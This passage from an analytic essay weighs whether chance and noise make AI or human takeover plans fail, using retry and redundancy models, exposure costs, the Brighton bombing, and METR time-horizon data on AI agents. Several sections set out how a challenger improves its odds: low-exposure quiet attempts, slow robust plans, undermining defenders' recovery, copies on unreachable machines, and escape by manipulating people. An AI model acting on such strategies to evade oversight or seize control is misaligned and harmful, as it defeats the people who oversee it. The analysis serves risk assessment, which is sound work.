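Small corrections keep an actor close to its original plan, but after a large enough surprise that plan may no longer be worth following. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that engineers usually design feedback rules using approximations that hold only near the planned path. A robot knocked far from that path may need a new plan, because the corrections can come too slowly, demand more force than the motors have, or drive the robot into an obstacle.

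*Receding-horizon planning* makes a new plan at every step. The controller measures the current state and works out the best sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps, say the next ten. It carries out the first action, discards the other nine, then measures and plans again, so each action is based on the latest measurement. The method became established in chemical plants in the 1970s because chemical processes change slowly enough that the computers of the time could keep up. Robots now replan this way tens or hundreds of times a second.

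Replanning can lead an actor, through a series of steps that each looked sensible, into a position with no way out. Gammelli and colleagues describe a self-driving car that approaches an obstacle at high speed. If it plans only a short distance ahead, it may start braking too late, and by then no plan can prevent the crash. One remedy is to require that every plan end in a state known to allow safe operation afterward. A challenger who followed this rule would take only steps that left a way to retreat, and so would have to give up many of the boldest moves.

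### How retries change the odds

A plan with twenty steps at 90% each succeeds only 12% of the time if the challenger gets one try per step. If the challenger can try each step up to k times, and the tries are independent, a step fails only when all k tries fail. The plan's chance of success is then

P = (1 − 0.1ᵏ)²⁰.

The challenger's chance of completing all twenty steps is 82% with two tries per step and 98% with three. Most steps succeed on the first try, so a challenger allowed three tries per step needs only about 22 tries on average to finish.

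The odds are much worse if some of the steps are *irreversible*, meaning that the challenger can neither repair nor retry a failure. If one of the twenty steps is irreversible and the rest allow three tries, the plan succeeds 88% of the time. If five are irreversible, it succeeds 58% of the time, and nearly all of the risk comes from those five. A skeptic's case that a plan will probably fail therefore depends mainly on how many of its steps are irreversible.

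These figures assume that the challenger knows at once whether a step has failed. In practice, an error may go unnoticed for a while and do its damage later. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, offer a simple model of this. They study AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with many steps, but the model would fit a conspiracy equally well. At any time a run is clean, contaminated or failed. A contaminated run contains an error that hasn't ruined it yet, like a plot that includes an informer. Three rates determine what happens at each step:

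- A clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, the error rate.
- A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, the recovery rate.
- A contaminated run fails permanently with probability b, the failure rate.

Wang and colleagues set q at 3% and b at 5% as illustrative values, not measured ones. If the agent never recovers from an error (r = 0), a run has about an 11% chance of surviving 100 steps, and about half of the surviving runs are contaminated. If r is 25%, the chance rises to about 64%, and most surviving runs are clean.

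Recovery makes such a difference because a contaminated run must eventually either recover or fail. The chance that it fails before it recovers is b/(r + b), which is 100% when r is zero but only one in six when r is 25%. Over a long run, the hazard rate is therefore roughly

q × b/(r + b),

which is 3% per step without recovery and 0.5% with it. To survive 100 steps as often without ever recovering, the agent would have to make about 80% fewer errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on the recovery rate.

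That conclusion depends partly on the numbers chosen. Halving the error rate halves this hazard whatever the recovery rate is, and an agent that already recovers from most errors gains less from recovering faster. Recovery also doesn't make arbitrarily long plans safe. With a 25% recovery rate, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 1%. Still, a forecaster who knows how often a challenger makes mistakes but not how often it fixes them can't say much about its chances.

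### Four conditions for replanning

Replanning can rescue a failed step only if the challenger notices the error and can repeat the step in time. The second try must also not fail for the same reason as the first. Only some steps in a seizure of power would meet all these conditions.

A challenger who loses a vote in parliament knows as soon as the count is announced, but one who recruits an officer secretly loyal to the government may not find out until the arrests begin. Today's AI agents also have trouble noticing errors that give no clear signal. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of survival in a simulated world, every agent that began to starve eventually found food, but agents often neglected preparations when no error message prompted them. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents flagged 91% of explicit errors from their tools but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible.

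So far, agents' ability to notice their own errors has improved much less than their ability to complete tasks. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to take over their own failing runs without any hint that something was wrong. From a clean start, the weakest model completed 5% of tasks and the strongest, GPT 5.5, completed 85%, but the share of errors that the models noticed rose by only 17.5 percentage points, to at most 38%. The strongest models rescued fewer than a quarter of the failing runs, and no model recovered from a planning mistake without a hint. Models released since then may do better.

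An agent may notice an error and still not fix it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used language models to judge runs in which an agent had made a mistake. In 38.5% of the runs, the agent never flagged the error in its reasoning, but in 72.6% it kept acting without correcting the error. Some agents must therefore have noticed that something was wrong and carried on anyway.

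The next condition is that the challenger can repeat the step. If one donor refuses to give money, the challenger can ask another. But the challenger probably can't repeat a surprise arrest of the head of government, because after a failed attempt the guards will be ready. Other steps are dangerous to repeat because the first try may have worked. If a messenger doesn't return, the plotters don't know whether the order arrived, and a second order may send another regiment to the same bridge. AI agents often make the mistake of repeating a step that already worked. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which an agent's request went through but the confirmation was lost, and simply retrying duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

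Time also limits replanning. A party that loses an election can try again in a few years, whereas plotters who must control the capital before loyal troops arrive may have only hours. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the general point that feedback works only within the limits of an actor's sensors, its means of acting and the speed of the whole loop. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponents has an advantage when thinking is the slow step, but a much smaller one when it has to wait for a factory to open or a crowd to gather.

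Finally, a retry helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first try. If fog delays one courier, the next may well get through, but soldiers who refuse an order because they think the new ruler has no right to give it will probably refuse again. Suppose that half of the 10% failure rate in the twenty-step plan has a permanent cause, so that each step has a 5% chance of being impossible for this challenger however often it tries. With three tries per step, the plan then succeeds 36% of the time instead of 98%, and further tries add almost nothing.

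Permanent causes of error often lie in the planner's own beliefs. Wang and colleagues judged that in 56 of the 95 failed runs they studied, returning the agent to an earlier point would only have led it to repeat the same faulty plan or policy. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that language models don't reliably improve their reasoning by checking it without outside feedback.

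Failures with a permanent cause usually come from ignorance or lack of skill rather than noise. Failures caused by noise are less likely to recur, although lasting bad luck, such as a hard winter, can spoil every attempt made during it. The case for premise 2 therefore rests mostly on errors that the challenger notices too late, steps it can't repeat and deadlines it can't move.

### Plans that tolerate surprise

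A capable challenger can take these conditions into account when it chooses its plan. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay argued that a superintelligence asked to solve a problem would come up with plans that "do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". Another pointed out that expert pinball players keep the ball where they can control it instead of trying to forecast a long series of bounces. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* generalized this, arguing that a player who can see where neighboring paths diverge can steer away from those places without the perfect measurements that prediction would require.

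If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* makes a related argument using chess. We can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program, but we can easily predict that it will beat us. Similarly, the argument goes, a smarter AI's actions would be harder to predict, but it would be easier to predict that the AI would get what it wanted. The example shows that an outcome can be predictable when the moves aren't, but chess has very little noise. Both players see the whole board and every piece goes where the player puts it, so Stockfish never needs a plan that would still work if a piece landed on the wrong square.

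The commenters are right that some plans can succeed even though parts of the world are unpredictable. No sensible challenger would choose a plan that depended entirely on the effect of a slight change in tone of voice. A challenger that gradually earned money, acquired computers and made itself useful to many people could continue after losing any one customer or machine.

However, perhaps few plans of this kind end in control of a country or the world. A challenger who makes the preparations robust may still have to risk everything on an open bid for power. Avoiding irreversible steps also takes time, during which other things can go wrong. If we ignore all other steps, a fast plan with five irreversible steps, each with a 90% chance of success, succeeds 59% of the time. A slow plan that has only one such step but takes five years succeeds 49% of the time if there is a 1% chance each month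 that something ends it, and 67% of the time if the monthly chance is 0.5%.

If the plans that best tolerate surprise are slow, noise may still make a sudden takeover unlikely, though it does much less to prevent a gradual one.

### Defenders also replan

The retry calculation leaves out anything the challenger's opponents do while it tries again, but real defenders also observe and adjust. A government that discovers a plot can replace officers, change passwords and move its leaders. Another commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay argued that defenders who observe and respond more often can cancel out a cleverer opponent's interference with much less intelligence than the opponent needed to plan it. Defenders could also base some of their decisions on random numbers that the challenger can neither predict nor influence, for example by choosing at random which accounts to audit.

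Defenders have an easier task in one respect. They have to restore a state they know well, often using established routines, while the challenger has to reach a state that nobody has experienced. But like the robot's local corrections, those routines work best against small disturbances. After a large shock, defenders, like the challenger, need a new plan and have to notice their errors, repeat failed steps and find the time.

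Challengers sometimes have tighter feedback loops than defenders. A committee that meets once a month can't keep up with an opponent that changes its plan every hour. The commenter who favored the defenders also made an exception for an attack that reliably disables them. A challenger can lower the defenders' recovery rate by cutting their communications or persuading them that a warning was a false alarm, and this may help it more than any improvement to its own plan.

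## Spare routes, repeated attempts and the cost of exposure

Some plans fail despite replanning. Premise 4 of the asymmetry claim is that a challenger whose plan fails loses its chance. A challenger might avoid this by preparing several routes at once, or by surviving the failure and trying again. In the tennis club, the member could collect signatures while urging the chair's friends to talk him into retiring. If both efforts failed, she could try again next year, unless the club had expelled her.

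### Several routes at once

Suppose m independent routes lead to the same goal, and each succeeds with probability s. They all fail with probability (1 − s)ᵐ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ.

If a usurper has three independent routes to power, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%. Engineers call spare routes, components or copies *redundancy*, and it is the most direct reply to the claim that chance ruins takeover plans.

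The routes may share a weakness, though. If an AI runs all three from one data center, a fire there stops them all. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, meaning one event that defeats several supposedly independent components at once. If only a common cause can defeat the routes, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of success is 30%, the same as with one route. Intermediate cases are more likely. Suppose a common cause strikes half the time, and each route otherwise has an independent 60% chance of success. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but three routes together have a 47% chance, and adding more routes could never raise it above 50%.

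The value of spare routes also depends on where they are in the plan. Suppose a plan has three stages, each with three independent routes that have a 30% chance of working. A challenger that picks one route per stage succeeds 2.7% of the time. Running three complete plans side by side, with no switching between them, raises this to 8%. If the challenger can try all three routes at every stage and continue from any that works, it succeeds 28% of the time, because success at one stage can be followed by any working route at the next.

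Spare routes also make secrecy harder. Suppose each route has a 10% chance of being discovered before the challenger is ready, and discovering one exposes them all. If each route would otherwise succeed 30% of the time, the challenger's overall chance of success is 27% with one route, 48% with three and 50% with four. After that it falls, to 34% with ten routes, so a challenger that has to hide can have too many spares.

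### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The best-known theoretical result on redundancy concerns computers. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could work reliably if every part sometimes gave the wrong answer. Small errors can accumulate over a long calculation until the output is no better than a coin toss, and much the same worry applies to long takeover plans.

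Von Neumann's remedy is to run three copies of a machine on the same input and take the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The part that counts the votes also errs, with probability ε, so the chance of a wrong answer after the vote is

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With a vote counter that errs 1% of the time, one round of voting cuts an error rate of 10% to 3.7%, and a second round cuts it to 1.4%. With a counter that errs 20% of the time, voting raises the error rate from 10% to 22%, then to 27%, and eventually toward 50%. Repeated voting holds errors at a low level when the counter's error rate, ε, is below 1/6, but no amount of voting helps above that threshold.

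That calculation covers the most favorable arrangement. To prove that any network could be made reliable, von Neumann needed parts that err less than 0.73% of the time, and each extra step in the calculation tripled the number of parts. A 160-step calculation would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts. He therefore proposed a design that needs fewer parts, which carries each message on a bundle of thousands of wires. At least 93% of the wires must agree for the message to count, and after each operation a restoring stage brings more of the wires back into agreement. This works if parts err less than about 1.07% of the time. For parts that err 0.5% of the time, bundles of around 20,000 wires were enough for every case he considered. Increasing the bundles from 14,000 to 17,500 wires made one machine about 1,600 times as reliable.

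Later work made the thresholds more exact. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that the limit is about 8.9% for tree-shaped networks of parts with two inputs each. For parts with three inputs, Hajek and Weller had already shown that von Neumann's one-sixth is the true limit. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, reviews a proof that a circuit built to control noise needs more successive layers than a noiseless one, so the protection makes it slower as well as larger.

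These results show that a plan carried out by unreliable agents can be reliable. But they require errors to be independent, and von Neumann called his own assumption about errors unrealistic, since a part's failure rate may change with its inputs, history and surroundings. He also warned that when signals loop back through the same parts, a machine can preserve and amplify its mistakes. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) describes alternating between computation and error correction as the hallmark of his method. Conspirators who could rarely risk meeting to compare notes would be unable to correct their errors this way.

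Voting also requires the same job to be done many times. Thousands of copies of an AI could check one another's calculations, although they may well share the same mistakes, but the outcome of a coup can't be decided by a majority of several attempts. Von Neumann noticed a similar limit in machines that carry each message on a single wire. The output of such a machine can't be more reliable than its last part, however good the rest is. If a takeover ends in a single irreversible step, redundancy in the preparations can't make the whole plan more reliable than that step.

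Defenders can use redundancy too, and they seldom need to hide it. A country can openly have several police forces, courts of appeal and backup power stations. But these spares may also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards against a dangerous AI, each of which fails 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI safe against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or developers' unwillingness to make the sacrifices that safety requires. They tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure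 how strong the correlation is, but it is a good reason not to estimate the chance that all the safeguards fail by multiplying their failure rates.

### How independent are the routes to catastrophe?

Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) argues that AI could become dangerous through many alternative pathways, so blocking one is not enough. Sotala is responding to people who reject warnings about AI because the scenarios seem to require a long series of events. For example, a powerful AI confined to keep it from acting freely in the world could escape by manipulating someone or exploiting a technical flaw. A company could release it to keep up with competitors, or because its developers wrongly believed it was safe. Others might think it wrong to confine such a mind, and someone close to death or losing a war might gamble on its help. The AI could also officially remain an adviser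 while nobody dared to overrule it.

Sotala points to automated trading as evidence that companies will hand over control despite the danger. Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software fault, but financial firms still trusted algorithms with enormous sums.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, extends the argument to the capabilities an AI would need. It might not have to surpass humans at everything if it were good enough at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. In one of Sotala's scenarios, companies and governments gradually hand their functions to AI systems because these do the work well, until the systems make all the decisions.

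However, many of these alternatives would get an AI through only one stage of a takeover. An AI that has gained its freedom still has to overcome whatever resistance it meets. If an AI has a 90% chance of getting free by one path or another, and a 20% chance of winning once free, its total chance is 18%, and more ways of getting free can't raise that above 20%. The forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out that real disasters combine both structures. For example, a disaster might happen if two conditions both hold, or if a third holds alone.

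The pathways to freedom look fairly independent where they depend on different people. One company's decision to release its AI has little to do with whether another company's AI finds a flaw in its confinement. But a frightening accident could close several pathways at once by making companies, governments and researchers more cautious. Conversely, if a new training method made every developer's systems much better at deceiving people, escape and misplaced confidence would both become more likely.

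Sotala also considers more than takeover. He counts an AI as having a "major strategic advantage" if it could cause a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths, even if it could not take over the world. A status quo could survive such a catastrophe, so part of his list is evidence about damage rather than about who would win. The gradual scenario is the most serious challenge to the asymmetry claim, because when people hand over control willingly, there may be no failed attempt to detect.

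### What a failed attempt costs

For a challenger that does make an open or risky attempt, premise 4 depends on *exposure*, the chance that a failed attempt alerts the defender and ends further attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failure ends the campaign with probability d. Let W be the chance that the challenger eventually wins. It can win on the first attempt, or it can fail, survive the failure and be back where it started:

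W = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)W.

Solving for W gives

W = s / (s + (1 − s)d).

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and every failure ends the campaign, W is also 10%. W rises to 18% if half the failures end the campaign, and to 69% if only 5% do.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Every failure ends the campaign | 50% do | 20% do | 5% do | 1% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
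| 10% | 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% | 92% |
| 30% | 30% | 46% | 68% | 90% | 98% |

The same formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The odds of eventual victory are the odds of a single attempt divided by d. Making each failure a tenth as likely to end the campaign therefore helps the challenger as much as improving the odds of each attempt tenfold.

Exposure can therefore matter more than the number of steps. A ten-step plan with a 90% chance of success at each step succeeds 35% of the time, and a twenty-step plan 12%. But if the challenger with the longer plan can start again after 95% of its failures, it eventually wins 73% of the time, while a challenger with the shorter plan and only one chance wins 35% of the time. A skeptic who counts steps but doesn't estimate d may be leaving out the most important number.

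The formula assumes that s and d stay constant and that time is unlimited. Both assumptions overstate the chances of a persistent challenger whose opponents learn. Suppose its chance of success is 10% on the first attempt but halves after each failure because the defender closes the gap it used. Even if no failure ended the campaign, the challenger would eventually win only about 19% of the time. A challenger that learns faster than its opponents would do better than the formula suggests. If failures have a permanent cause, repeating the whole attempt helps no more than retrying a step within a plan.

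For d to be high for an AI, people would have to notice an attempted takeover, understand what it was and then stop the AI from trying again. In Harms's account of near misses, four things still have to go right after an AI has done something frightening. If each of them has an 80% chance, d is 41%, and a challenger with a 10% chance of winning each attempt eventually wins 21% of the time.

A careful challenger would also choose attempts that look harmless when they fail. An official who proposes a small extension of his powers and loses the vote can propose another next year, while one who sends soldiers to the parliament probably can't. Quiet attempts may be less likely to succeed, but they can still be worthwhile. If a quiet approach has half the chance of success per attempt as a bold one but a fifth of the chance of exposure, the odds of eventual victory are two and a half times as high.

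### Defense over time

Repeated attempts put the defender in the position that premise 1 describes for the challenger, because it must repel every attempt to stay in control. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability s, the defender survives n of them with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. A defender with a 99% chance of repelling each attempt has only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. To have a 99% chance of surviving a hundred, it would need about a 99.99% chance of repelling each one.

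A threat that looks negligible in any one year can be substantial over a long period. NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?* reports that in the 1910s a national leader had a nearly 1% chance of being assassinated in a given year, and that the figure later fell below 0.3%. At a constant 1% a year, an office would have a 37% chance of going a century without an assassination; at 0.3%, the chance would be 74%. However, an office usually survives the death of the person who holds it.

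Correlation between attempts improves the defender's chances for a given average rate, just as correlation between steps improves a challenger's. Suppose an observer thinks a defender is equally likely to be impossible to topple or to have a 2% chance of losing to each attempt. The average is 1%, but the chance of surviving a hundred attempts is 57%, compared with 37% if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success. A government that has survived many plots is also more likely than average to be good at surviving them, though its record is less reassuring if the next challenger uses methods that no earlier challenger used.

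A high d protects the defender against repeated attempts by one challenger, but not against a succession of different challengers. Suppose each challenger has a 10% chance of winning per attempt, and each failure has a 50% chance of ending its campaign. Each challenger then eventually wins 18% of the time. If five of them try in turn, and their outcomes are independent, the defender has about a 37% chance of outlasting them all. Sotala imagines a similar world, where many weak AI systems defect despite low odds of success because each fears that a rival will act first.

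### Two security maxims

On 12 October 1984 the Irish Republican Army (IRA) tried to kill the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, and her cabinet with a bomb in the Grand Hotel in Brighton. The bomb killed five people, but Thatcher survived. In its statement claiming responsibility, the IRA told the government that "we only have to be lucky once; you will have to be lucky always" (quoted in The Journal, *30 years ago tonight, the IRA tried to murder Margaret Thatcher*, 2014). People who work in security often make a similar point by saying that the attacker needs to succeed only once.

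Luck did play a large part. The bomber, Patrick Magee, had hidden the device weeks earlier with a long-delay timer. According to *Strange case of ‘Roy Walsh’, the bomber who tried to kill Thatcher* (Carroll, 2023), falling masonry just missed Thatcher's suite, and she would almost certainly have been killed or seriously injured if she had been in her bathroom. The IRA had been lucky too. Magee had checked in under the name of an IRA bomber already in an English prison, and the police, who made only a cursory search of the hotel, did not notice.

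The opposite maxim comes from computer security. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, studied well-funded groups that spend years breaking into the same organizations. They divide an intrusion into seven stages:

1. The intruders research their target.
2. They build a weapon, such as a document with hidden malicious code.
3. They deliver it, perhaps by email.
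4. The code exploits a flaw in the software or tricks the user.
5. It installs a way back in.
6. It opens a channel through which the intruders can give commands.
7. They steal or damage what they came for.

Hutchins and colleagues call this a "kill chain" because the defender can defeat the whole intrusion by stopping any one stage. They conclude that attackers have no inherent advantage, contrary to conventional wisdom.

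On their account, repetition is a liability for the attacker. Intruders reuse tools and infrastructure to save money, so each attempt gives the defender clues for stopping the next. In one illustration, a group makes three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover that the weapon used a previously unknown software flaw. In March the intruders change the packaging and delivery and get past those defenses, but they use the same flaw, which the defenders now know about. By June the defenders have protections at several stages. Repeated attempts help defenders only if they detect them and learn from them faster than intruders change their methods.

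The two maxims can both be true because one describes a single attempt and the other describes many. An attacker has to get through every link for an attempt to succeed, but the defender has to stop every attempt. Suppose a defender has an independent 50% chance of stopping an intrusion at each of the seven stages. Each attempt then has a 0.8% chance of succeeding, but a hundred attempts have a 54% chance of producing at least one success. The kill chain favors the defender when attempts are few, the links have no substitutes and the defenses don't share a weakness such as one stolen password. The IRA's maxim favors the attacker when failure does it so little harm that it can try many times, and a single success is enough.

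Neither condition of the IRA's maxim fully held at Brighton. Killing Thatcher would not have given the IRA control of Britain, and would not by itself have ended British rule in Northern Ireland. The failure also did the IRA considerable damage. Police matched a print on the hotel's registration card to Magee, and in June 1985 they arrested him in Glasgow with four others who were planning more bombings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Combating terrorism/Turning world against terrorists. Britain gains on IRA terror* reported that clues from the rubble had led to at least 12 detentions and exposed a plan to bomb 12 seaside resorts. In *Terrorist threat in the 1980s*, written for the website of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, the historian Christopher Andrew says that Brighton and other attacks in 1984 raised awareness of terrorism. MI5 set up its first branch devoted entirely to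 counterterrorism that year.

But the IRA survived the loss of Magee's unit, and by 1988 it was preparing an attack in Gibraltar. Exposure nearly destroyed the unit but did much less damage to the organization. A similar distinction could matter for AI. If defenders catch one copy of a system attempting a takeover and can then find and shut down all the others, d is high. It is much lower if other copies run on computers that the defenders can't identify or reach, or if rival developers keep building similar systems.

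## How AI agents fare on long chains of steps

Researchers can't run trial takeovers, but they do measure how AI agents perform on long tasks, and those measurements bear on premises 1 and 2. If the effects of chance accumulate over a long plan and nothing corrects them, agents should fail more often as tasks get longer, and they do. It is much less clear how much of that failure is due to chance, or how it would carry over to a contest with opponents.

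### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, produces the best-known measurements. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled people to do the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same task to an AI agent several times. From the results on all the tasks, it fits a curve for the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

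P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the *time horizon*, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply its chances fall as tasks get longer. If β is 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

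Horizons have grown quickly, from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to about 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons would grow from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, a person's working year, in about two years, compared with about four years at the older pace.

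The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it had in May 2026, because few of those tasks are that long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

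Equal jumps in the horizon may also represent unequal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. They accept that horizons have grown exponentially, but see no reason why the relation between human time and difficulty should stay the same for tasks longer than today's, which take up to about 30 hours. A plan to seize power would probably take much longer than 30 hours.

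### Work without a clear score

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program that scores the result. The November update added more open-ended tasks, and models performed worse where feedback was slow or unclear. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a computer can check a proof or a program but hard when success is poorly defined or takes months to show.

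Figures from inside AI companies are also less impressive than the benchmarks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes data that OpenAI published on its own agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Naam extrapolated from benchmarks to get 26.7 hours for the best models in September. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, which works out to about 12 minutes. Part of the gap may exist because Naam had to convert scores from a different index to get the 26.7 hours.

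Many steps in a takeover would give slow or unclear feedback. A challenger that flatters a general may not learn for months whether the general is loyal, and no program can score the attempt. An AI's horizon on software tasks therefore probably overstates how well it would do at the political steps. Human challengers get the same poor feedback, but they have more practice with it.

### A constant risk of failure

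The rule pⁿ suggests a simple explanation of why agents fail more often on longer tasks. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute a person would need. Its chance of success then halves with each additional h of task length:

P(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Ord found that this fitted METR's data well. If it is right, skeptics have a strong case, because an agent would complete 25% of tasks twice as long as its horizon but only one in a thousand tasks ten times as long.

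In January 2026, Hamilton tested this with a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machines wear out:

P(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

The scale s stretches the curve, and the shape k determines how the hazard rate changes over time. If k is 1, the rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. The rate rises if k is above 1, as it does for an aging car, and falls if k is below 1, as it does for a new business that becomes safer after a difficult first year. Hamilton estimated k to be between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Each time the elapsed time doubles, the hazard rate falls by 24% if k is 0.6 and by 35% if k is 0.37. Ord then withdrew the hypothesis, writing that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

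All these curves can pass through the same horizon and still disagree widely about much longer tasks.

| Task length relative to the horizon | Constant hazard (k = 1) | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 | METR's curve (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% | 9% |
| 100 times | practically 0 | 0.002% | 2% | 1% |

A takeover plan may well belong in the bottom row, where the estimates range from nearly zero to 2%. The existing data include too few tasks far beyond the best agents' horizon to show which estimate is right.

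The high-reliability end of the curve is just as uncertain. A challenger with many steps to complete needs to know how long a task it can complete 99% of the time. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, that length is about 14 minutes under a constant hazard rate, about 10 minutes under METR's curve with β = 1, and about 50 seconds under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

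### Hard tasks and bad luck

The success curve compares different tasks, so it can fall more and more slowly even if no single task gets safer as it goes on. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 5% risk of failure per hour and the other half a 50% risk. The average success rate then falls from 100% to 73% as tasks lengthen from zero to one hour, but only from 40% to 38% as they lengthen from five hours to six. The curve flattens because most of the agent's successes on long tasks come from the easy half. A challenger would seem to benefit if a plan became safer after surviving its early steps, but a falling hazard rate across tasks doesn't by itself show that this happens.

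Zhao proves a general version of this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). If tasks differ in difficulty, a Weibull curve fitted across all of them can have a given k when each task's own k is that value or any higher one. Hamilton's k of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a risk of failure that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. Ord had mentioned in a footnote to the 2025 essay that averaging over different tasks could make the hazard rate seem to fall. Hamilton's figure for people may have a similar explanation, because the people METR times differ in skill.

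Running the same agent on the same task several times gives better evidence about the role of chance. METR reports that on tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would have been about 60% if runs were independent and an agent's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes humans.

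So at an agent's 50% horizon, many failures come from tasks it consistently can't do, rather than from chance. If every task near the horizon were a coin toss, an agent allowed three tries would complete 88% of them. If a third are certain successes, a third are certain failures and a third are coin tosses, three tries raise the agent's success rate from 50% to 63%.

OpenAI's internal figures suggest the same thing, if they describe comparable work. With a constant hazard rate, an agent that completes nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks would have an 80% horizon of a little under an hour. Naam's figure of 12 minutes implies a much flatter curve, which could easily result from mixing tasks that are trivial for the agent with tasks it can't do at all.

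The horizon data are therefore weak evidence that noise defeats long plans, and better evidence that a given challenger will fail at some steps however often it tries them. A challenger that knew its own abilities could avoid those steps, but it could hardly know whether it can complete a step that nobody has attempted.

### Steps that get harder in longer tasks

Zhao also used METR's repeated runs to test whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. In the newer version of the data, nine of the ten leading models showed signs of a rising risk, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks that humans had been timed on. The calculation also assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if the task ended there.

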